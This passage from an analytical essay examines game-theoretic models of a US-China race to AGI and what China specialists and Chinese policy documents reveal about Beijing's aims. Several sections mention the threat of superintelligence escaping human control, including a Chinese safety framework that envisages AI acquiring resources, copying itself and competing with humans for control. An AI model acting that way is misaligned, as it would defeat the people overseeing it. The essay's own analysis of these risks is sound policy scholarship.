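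The fairly tough governments' honesty also helps the normal ones. Fear had spread from each government to another slightly less willing to arm, but once the fairly tough governments identify themselves, it can no longer spread through them to the normal ones. A normal government that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either very tough or normal, and if very tough governments are rare, it can risk not arming.

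How much talking achieves depends on the share of governments that are committed to racing. In the example where that share is 5 percent, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give mutual restraint a little over 40 percent of the time, compared with never when the governments can't talk. If the gain from arming alone were 0.001, so that only one government in a thousand was committed to racing, talk would produce mutual restraint about 85 percent of the time. As committed racers become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls toward zero.

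Talk also carries a risk, because very tough governments sometimes arm against peaceful ones that believed them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's but did not intend to keep the agreement. They show that talk cannot prevent an otherwise certain arms race without leaving this risk in place. The model also does not guarantee that talk will help, because it is also stable for both governments to ignore what the other says. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk is useless because each side will race whatever it hears.

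### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, applied this sort of reasoning directly to AGI. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them gets to AGI first. The model uses four quantities:

- A is the value of being first.
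- B is the value of being second, which may still be considerable, since the second country can use AGI once the other has built it.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one-half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, each country should accelerate whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The countries can then settle together at either pace, but both would be better off at the baseline.

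For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 24, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each still wants to accelerate if the other does. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how sure a country must then be of its rival's restraint, but their payoffs imply that it should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is greater than the gain divided by the cost. With a cost of 24, that threshold is 16/24, or two-thirds, as in the table at the start. If the cost doubled to 48, the threshold would fall to one-third.

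The model assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which may make restraint look harder than it is. Under this assumption, the United States cannot reduce the danger by holding back once China has accelerated. If a second racer added to the danger, there would be some reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues mention adding this effect as a possible extension.

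Another version of the model lasts for many rounds, each with a fixed chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. If AGI does not arrive, both countries collect some returns from their progress and choose again, so each can react to what the other has done. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

This can make restraint the better choice even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is 16, the shared loss is 10, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and the returns along the way are the same at either pace. A country that accelerates alone comes out 6 ahead if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the rival accelerates too, and the country loses 10 without improving its chance of being first. On average it loses 8.4, because a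 10 percent chance of gaining 6 adds 0.6 and a 90 percent chance of losing 10 subtracts 9.

The threat weakens as AGI gets closer. In this example, accelerating becomes the better choice once the chance of AGI arriving within one round exceeds 62.5 percent. A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so restraint lasts longer if each side can quickly see what the other is doing.

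### What the RAND model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of AGI's benefits and risks. This simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves out what the structural and specialist views disagree about, because no specialist is needed to find out what Chinese leaders think if they see AGI exactly as American leaders do.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that differing perceptions, private information and unequal payoffs, among other things, could change their results. They also cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may be more interested in spreading AI widely once somebody has developed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) does use games in which a state's intentions are private, to study costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile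 aims would lose too much by faking.

Suppose each country in the RAND model has its own numbers. If Chinese leaders see no advantage in being first, because they expect to copy whatever the Americans build, then A is no greater than B for China, and its best choice is the baseline pace even if the United States accelerates. China is then Karl Mueller's "fast follower". At the other extreme, Chinese leaders might value being first so highly that they would accelerate whatever the United States did. The table gives the best American choice in each case, assuming the United States gains 16 from accelerating alone.

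| | China keeps to the baseline whatever happens | China accelerates whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States puts the shared cost at 24** | Baseline | Accelerate |
| **The United States puts the shared cost at 10** | Accelerate | Accelerate |

China's aims change the best American choice only in the top row, where American leaders think the risks of accelerating outweigh the gain. An American who thinks the risks are small can consistently ignore the specialists. That is harder for someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence might escape human control, unless they also think the benefit of leading outweighs that danger.

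### Does fear of losing control change the game?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the usual assumptions of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous, even for the country in front.

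If one country were close to building an AI system that could defeat any army, a rival that understood this would have good reason to attack its data centres before the system was finished. If the leader did finish, losing control of the system would be a catastrophe. Control would also be harder than usual, because an advantage this large probably requires AI to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to develop safety methods. If control succeeded, the few people who held it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer both holding back to racing alone.

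The paper's printed table seems to have two numbers swapped, since it makes restraint the best choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts the text. With those numbers switched back, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a race between both countries 1, and restraint alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains is greater than one-ninth. This fits the paper's argument that verification (checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement) could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

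The low threshold comes from the assumption that racing alone is worth 2 when joint restraint is worth 10. Someone who thought the leader would probably avoid war and keep control of its AI might value racing alone at 11, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think the value is low if a decisive advantage is possible, but a government will act on their reasoning only if its leaders believe it.

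An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much can depend on China. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20 percent. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why states might accept a risk to all humanity. But the 20 percent is an estimate of what China will do. If a specialist persuaded the government that the figure was 5 percent, it should wait.

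Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments understand superintelligence, but specialists disagree about whether they do. If Chinese leaders have not grasped its importance, Katzke and Futerman say, the United States has no reason to race, since the usual reason is that China is racing too. A supporter of racing could answer that this would be the ideal time to build a lead, before Beijing caught on. That answer has some force, but it relies on a claim about what Beijing currently believes.

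Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control would have to be before self-interest favoured a pause. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. The best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

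They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Best choice for each country | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the other does | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other will pause, otherwise race | Trust |
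| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

A rival's intentions matter only in the middle row. Leaders don't need to know anything about their rival if they think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, or if they think the two are about equally important. Roussel and colleagues also find a fourth possibility, which they call Subversion, when one country is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the country behind races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

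The boundaries move a good deal with the assumptions. If the technology is twice as uncertain, the middle row runs from about 0.8 to 2.2. In the formulas, a country that pauses can still win, slowly and safely, so a "pause" is closer to careful development than to a ban. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of winning, which would change the figures.

Like the RAND researchers, Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same cost of catastrophe and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that governments are coming to see this cost as higher, which would make a pause more likely. As evidence, they cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. The polls are mostly of Americans, including one in which 61 percent said that AI poses risks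 to humanity, so they are not much evidence of what Chinese leaders think. If American leaders put the cost at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 1, China would race and the United States should race as well. If Chinese leaders instead put it at 10, both countries could pause.

### Uncertainty about capabilities

Some models of technology races deal with a different uncertainty, about what a rival can build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest such models for AI. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster becomes.

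"Racing to the Precipice" found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's skill, or even about their own. In one case, two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and skill matters about as much as cutting corners on safety. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. It rises to two-thirds if each team knows its own skill, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut more corners.

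This finding is about knowing a rival's skill, so it doesn't show that the United States is better off not knowing too much about China in general. Intentions enter the model separately, through what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which measures how bad each team thinks it would be if the other won. When nobody knows anyone's skill, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. If the American government learned that China would do little harm with a lead, it would have less enmity in this sense and less reason to cut corners.

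The finding about skill does not always hold either. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the country with the best combination of skill and speed will probably, but not certainly, win. When a small lead almost guarantees victory, making everyone's capabilities public is still more dangerous than each country knowing only its own, because countries that discover they are nearly even cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because countries that are far apart in capability find this out and compete less, and those that are close gain less by taking risks.

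Emery-Xu and colleagues let countries differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies, partly because research on war suggests that democracies try harder to limit casualties. In their model, an autocracy cuts more corners, and a democracy racing against it takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. They offer no direct evidence that Chinese leaders fear an AI disaster less than American leaders do. If both fear it about equally, an American government that assumes China fears it less will take unnecessary risks.

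## The specialists' case that Chinese aims change the right strategy

People who build formal models of a race need numbers for what China wants, fears and expects, and they mostly have to assume them. Specialists on China think they can improve on those assumptions. They read what Chinese officials, scientists and companies write, much of it for one another, and they know which of them have the money and authority to act on it.

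The specialists' argument starts from what American leaders say. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance worried that pausing AI development to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asserted that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The risk of moving too slowly depends on how fast China is moving and toward what, so Hegseth's comparison includes a factual claim about China that someone who reads Chinese and knows China's institutions can check.

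A country that mainly wants AI in its factories is a different competitor from one trying to build superintelligence. The specialists say that Americans who don't check China's aims tend to assume they match Silicon Valley's. A strategy for beating a rival to superintelligence could waste money against a country with more practical aims, or frighten it into changing those aims.

### Mirror-imaging

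Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world and its interests the way they do. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the gamble looked too dangerous to make sense. A spy plane photographed the missiles the following month. The leaders Butterfield described made nearly the opposite mistake by failing to see that a rival shared their fear.

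In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the American AI community was so sure AGI would transform the world that "people can't believe China isn't focused on this, as well". He said some of them wonder whether Beijing's stated focus on applications is a trick to hide an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere". Such a programme is possible, but anyone who treats Beijing's denials as proof of it can't learn about Beijing's aims from what it says.

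The same story describes a case where this sort of assumption may have misled American diplomats. In 2024 a large US delegation went to Switzerland with high hopes for talks on the dangers of AI, but the Chinese officials turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States is", meaning less convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. They therefore treated American worries about losing control of AI as academic.

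Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in those talks, is more suspicious. He doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks, and thinks it is behind because it is short of computing power. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic.

If Sullivan is right, an American negotiator's first job is to persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real. If Remler is right, those officials may understand the danger well enough and see an agreement mainly as a way to slow down the country in front. A warning about mirror-imaging doesn't settle which of them is right, since a rival sometimes does want what you want.

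### A rival with a different goal

Scott Kennedy, who works on Chinese business and economics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races". In his account, the United States is focused on achieving AGI, while China is focused on spreading AI through the rest of its economy, including manufacturing and humanoid robots. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly said on the New York Times podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it was hard to call this a race because the two countries' goals were so different.

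Jeffrey Ding's work suggests that the Chinese goal, as Kennedy describes it, could matter a great deal for national power. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that countries have risen to the top by spreading a widely useful technology through their whole economy, more than by dominating the most advanced new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

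According to Ding's theory, a China that never tried to build superintelligence could still overtake the United States. Ding doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His advice to Washington would therefore depend on Chinese abilities as well as Chinese aims. His historical cases are less persuasive to someone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects AI to take over AI research, since machine tools did not design better machine tools by themselves. If AI does take over that research, being first could matter more than it did in Ding's cases.

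Alvin Wang Graylin is a technology executive, not a China scholar, but he has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. His Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, divides competition in AI into four kinds.

| Contest | What decides it | Who Graylin thinks is concentrating on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple race | Reaching a benchmark first | United States |
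| Arms race | Secrecy and keeping technology from the rival | United States |
| Innovation race | Many rounds of useful inventions, with many winners | China |
| Platform race | How many people adopt and build on a technology | China |

Whether an action makes sense depends on the kind of contest. Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, lets anyone download its Qwen models. In an arms race this would be a mistake, because rivals could use them too, but Graylin explains that Alibaba did it to attract customers to its cloud business. He also thinks armies gain less from having the newest model than from testing and certifying a suitable one and training people to use it. A country a few months behind on benchmarks could be ahead in this work.

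Graylin also thinks Washington treats the contest as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, when it is closer to a repeated stag hunt. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares, the practical uses of AI. A hunter who goes after a stag alone catches nothing, so Graylin thinks the United States has chosen the worst position.

This analogy has a weakness, because nobody in the story can catch the stag alone, but the United States might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. Katzke and Futerman worry that it would succeed and then lose control. Graylin also grants that the national security side of the contest may be closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is a large concession, because people who hold the structural view care most about national security.

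On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, James Lindsay asked Graylin whether a race was the right way to think about AI. Graylin replied that the answer "changes how we approach what's happening from a policy perspective", a broader claim that does not depend on the analogy.

### Preparing for the wrong contest

Paul Triolo analysed Chinese technology for the US government for many years and now advises businesses. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), he traced American limits on chip exports to people worried about AI safety, who thought governments could control dangerous AI by controlling the hardware, and to officials in Washington, who were looking for "choke points" in technology supply chains. He thinks the focus then moved from preventing misuse by anyone to holding back China, without any effort to consult a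 wider group of people who understood Chinese politics, supply chains and companies' plans.

Triolo puts the cost of the resulting disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also warns of a more alarming risk to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing came to believe that American companies using those chips were close to AGI, he writes, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. An American effort to win the AI race could therefore help start a war.

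Part of Triolo's argument is close to the structural view. He writes that neither country will let the other reach AGI first without some response. But he thinks Chinese officials, though aware of the American idea of a decisive advantage, have probably not thought through what it implies. He argues that a dangerous Chinese reaction is likely once Beijing accepts the American idea, and that in 2025 there was still time to avoid that.

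Specialists also question AI companies' frequent claim that American restraint is pointless because China would never slow down. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had just heard Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, say something like this. He countered that China already regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does. Chinese companies must get their models certified before release, for example, and are liable for harm they cause. Sheehan has made a related argument about competitiveness in a commentary that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarised as "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off".

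These rules are good evidence that Beijing will accept some delay for the sake of control, and that regulation did not stop Chinese companies from doing well. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because making companies check a chatbot for forbidden political messages does not show that Beijing would stop a laboratory close to a decisive advantage.

Graylin and Triolo have both earned a living from business between the two countries, so a sceptical reader might suspect they want calmer relations out of self-interest. That doesn't make them wrong, but some writers who doubt the race suspect Silicon Valley of self-interest too.

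### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, is one of those writers. He studies the risks and governance of advanced AI and is not a China specialist. "The Most Dangerous Fiction", his chapter in a 2026 book on AI, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

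*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote that story stand to gain from investments or looser rules. The existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples of such promotion. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. Technology companies have made similar arguments in newspaper advertisements and at congressional hearings.

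Someone who profits from a claim may still be right, so these motives are only a reason to check what Americans say about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh did some of this checking with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who does specialise in Chinese AI. They wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent, and that it was unclear whether top leaders even saw it as a desirable goal. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They expected rivalry to continue, but thought that keeping it within safe limits required a better understanding of China's strategy.

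"Fiction" is a stronger word than this evidence supports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China "does not appear" to be racing and is not doing so "presently", which allows for a programme they had not seen or a later change of course. The title is also a warning that the story could come true if enough people act on it.

### Specialists who think China wants AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang are as much China specialists as Sheehan or Kennedy, and they think China's pursuit of AGI is real and that Americans have neglected it. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and edited a book on Chinese power and AI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, they said myths about China's quest for AGI were common, starting with one about translation.

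The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* literally means "general artificial intelligence". Some people argue that a Chinese official who uses it may only mean AI with many uses, such as a chatbot that can also write computer code. Hannas and Chang replied that "both sides are talking the same endgame". They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase.

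They added that China's approach differs from the American one in major ways. In their research, they point to Chinese scientists who hope to reach AGI by routes other than large language models, including brain-inspired designs. If those routes matter, an American who judged China's ambition only by the size of its language models would miss part of it. That American would also be mirror-imaging, by assuming that anyone who wants AGI must be trying to build it the way OpenAI is.

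Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the Communist Party is pursuing both AGI and practical uses of AI, rather than choosing practical uses over AGI, and that each helps the other. On this account, AI in factories produces income and public support, while advances at the frontier give China technology that no foreign government can cut off. If this is right, American officials would be wrong to relax because China is busy putting AI in factories, since that work also supports its pursuit of AGI.

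The Jamestown argument relies a good deal on inference. It treats a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping as a blueprint that presupposed an ambition to build AGI, while acknowledging that Xi did not use the term. But the release of two advanced Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, has given this view some support. After their release, a writer in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese companies were not working at the frontier, and blamed analysts who had taken Beijing's enthusiasm for economic uses of AI as a sign that it did not believe in AGI.

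China specialists can disagree this much partly because the same event often fits both readings. *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is a debate between an imaginary "Believer" and "Skeptic". The Believer points out that the founder of DeepSeek, whose stated goal is AGI, had just met Xi. The Skeptic answers that Chinese leaders meet many technology companies every year, and that hardware makers got the best seats at that meeting. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, especially on government policy, but said the question was flawed because it treated China as a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI and officials want practical results.

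Before asking whether China believes in AGI, Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that we ask what the questioner means by AGI and whom they mean by China. Answering those questions might resolve some of the dispute over translation. Hannas and Chang could be right about how Chinese writers generally use the phrase even if the Skeptic is right about what the Politburo, the party's top leadership, meant by it on one occasion.

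Specialists can hold this view without thinking China is harmless or uninterested in competing. Hannas and Chang want Washington to pay more attention to Chinese AGI research, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want it to seek more cooperation on safety. Both recommendations depend on what China is trying to do. Sheehan is hard to place on either side. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think they still have plenty to discuss.

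### When experts disagree and leaders change their minds

Someone who holds the structural view might see this as a good reason to ignore the specialists. If people who have spent their careers reading Chinese documents cannot agree on what Beijing wants, an official can hardly stake the country's safety on one specialist's answer. Even a correct answer could be out of date by next year.

The value of unreliable advice depends on the game. In the earlier assurance game, the United States gets 4 if both countries show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. A US official who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 percent should race, for an average of 2.5. A specialist who always predicted China's choice correctly would raise the average to 3, because the United States would get 4 half the time and 2 the other half. A specialist who was right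 80 percent of the time would raise the average from 2.5 to 2.7.

In this example, a specialist's advice is useful only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, the official should race whatever the specialist said. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect advice would be useless. The example treats China's choice as already made, but in reality that choice may depend on what the United States does.

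The specialists need to be fairly reliable, though not unanimous, and nobody has a long record of their AGI forecasts to check. The claims they agree on are probably more dependable than the ones they dispute. Kennedy and the Jamestown Foundation disagree about AGI, but both think Beijing badly wants AI throughout its economy. An official can plan for a strong industrial competitor without waiting for them to agree about AGI.

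The objection that leaders change their minds is harder to answer, and recent events support it. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders had once felt much less urgency than the Americans about the dangers of AI, but that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". ChinaTalk described its own debate as a snapshot of early 2025. In reply, the specialists offer a way to notice a change. ChinaTalk said that a turn toward AGI might show up if the government or major investors began radically concentrating resources while also changing their public tone.

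People who expect China to change course have to rely on similar judgements. Aschenbrenner's prediction that Beijing will race once it "wakes up" is a forecast about particular leaders, and someone who knows them is better placed to test it. Mearsheimer would answer, rightly, that no specialist can see five years ahead, but Washington may not need five years of warning. Even after a sudden change of mind, Beijing would need time to gather scattered chips into a few enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide. The official therefore needs to know how long China would take to turn a new aim into a serious attempt at AGI, and whether Washington would notice early enough to respond.

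## What the evidence says about Chinese aims

An official who asks what China wants from AI first has to decide whose aims matter. Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo set the direction, which ministries and local governments turn into targets, rules and grants. The armed forces have their own uses for AI, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the models, often to make money. These groups influence one another, but the government doesn't necessarily share a company's ambitions or get companies to act on its plans.

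Most of the evidence consists of words, which are easy to produce. An outsider can learn more from a plan with a budget or a deadline, or one that could lose an official a promotion, than from a speech in favour of progress. It therefore helps to ask what each document requires anyone to do.

### One phrase with two meanings

The dispute over whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI or only general-purpose AI affects how specialists read China's national plans. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas and Chang work, holds that China announced in a 2017 national plan that it intended to build AGI. But *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy Trivium China, describes the five-year plan of March 2026 as the first important national policy document to mention AGI. A Jamestown Foundation article quotes the Chinese phrase from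 the 2017 plan but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

One way to find out what Chinese leaders mean by a phrase is to see how party newspapers later explain it. In a debate that ChinaTalk staged in 2025, the Skeptic does this for "general-purpose AI", which top leaders first mentioned at a Politburo meeting in the spring of 2023. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, cited the meeting and explained how general-purpose AI differs from specialised AI. The article was about systems that can do several jobs, not ones that can outthink people.

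The same method gives a different result in 2026. In the new five-year plan, China's leaders call on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose large models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian concludes from this separation that the old reading was safe in 2017 but no longer is. In January 2026, People's Daily published a conversation that treated AGI and superintelligence as separate subjects. The Chinese phrase now seems to mean more than a versatile chatbot, but it still need not mean a machine that surpasses people at everything.

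The English abbreviation "AGI" is not much clearer in Chinese use. Qian found a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, whose joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Qian also studied "Way to AGI", an online guide whose community claims eight million members. Only three of the 129 foreign sources it recommends focus on AGI, and much of the rest of the site is about making money from chatbots. Counting every Chinese use of "AGI" as a sign of belief in it would greatly overstate that belief.

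### What the national plans ask for

In its 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the country's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. By 2030, it wanted China to be the main centre of AI innovation, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. China could meet all of these goals without AGI. The State Council did include general AI among its research topics, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the AI "megaproject" at the time spent only about $300 million across dozens of small projects.

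CSET examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to test whether the research was real. Most described routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. This is good evidence that some Chinese scientists are working towards AGI, but weaker evidence of the leadership's aims, since scientists in many countries study subjects that their governments have no plan to turn into a national programme.

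The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 has firmer targets. The plan, set out in the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), went to every provincial government and ministry and calls for faster adoption of AI in almost every part of the economy. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Officials could meet those targets with existing models.

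Jamestown, by contrast, argues that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national goal by building the economy around agents and large models. But none of the passages it quotes from the plan contains the Chinese phrase for AGI, and a government that only wanted more productive factories and quicker public services could have written all of them.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AGI in only one clause and, as Qian notes, not in the executive summary. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan mentions artificial intelligence (AI) more than 50 times*. In a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant guessed that anyone who gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages did not understand what it was.

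Another comment in that discussion gives a reason the clause might still matter. Provincial leaders' promotions usually depend partly on how well they carry out the five-year plan, so a mention there can direct money and effort in a way that the 2017 plan could not. The point is fair for five-year plans in general, but this clause's only instruction is to "explore". It sets no sum of money, date or test of success, so a provincial leader would be unlikely to fail to meet it.

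The wording was not new either. Jamestown quotes 2023 measures in which Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The city had already backed an institute for general AI, founded in 2020. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and held a competition for more than 300 teams, and in April 2025 Shanghai named several branches of AGI research to support, including AI for robots and AI modelled on the brain. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the details of such local policies were mostly about areas like health care and city management. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, and the projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips each. By then, American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

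Qian thinks scientists who care about AGI are nevertheless gaining influence with China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a meeting that Xi chaired. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical world. The new five-year plan encourages research on robots and on groups of cooperating agents, both of which Chinese scientists had already described as routes to AGI. But the officials who adopted this language may have been thinking of China's shrinking workforce when they approved money for robots.

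The armed forces have different aims again. According to the defence publisher Janes, the five-year plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networks. This commitment to military AI supports the modest version of the structural argument, which doesn't depend on a belief in superintelligence. It is weak evidence of any interest in AGI, because a drone can find a tank without general intelligence. Outsiders know less about the armed forces' plans than about any other group's, so the lack of public evidence of a military AGI programme is not very reassuring.

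### What Chinese officials fear

Until recently, China's leaders hardly ever discussed the dangers of very powerful AI, which supported doubts that Beijing believed in AGI. Chinese regulators were the first to change this. In September 2024 they published a safety framework that did not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. A year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 they issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These guidelines set the most demanding requirements of any official statement about control, but they deal with the agents that companies sell today.

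At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, believes this was the first time Xi had mentioned loss of control in connection with AI specifically. But in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, she warned that Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for Chinese technology. She was not sure that Xi shared the worries of Western safety researchers.

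The checkable promises in the speech were 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes, and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi gave no date, budget or responsible body for preventing a loss of control. The summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) omits his sentence about preventing it but keeps the one on human control. Xi also did not suggest slowing AI development, and wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

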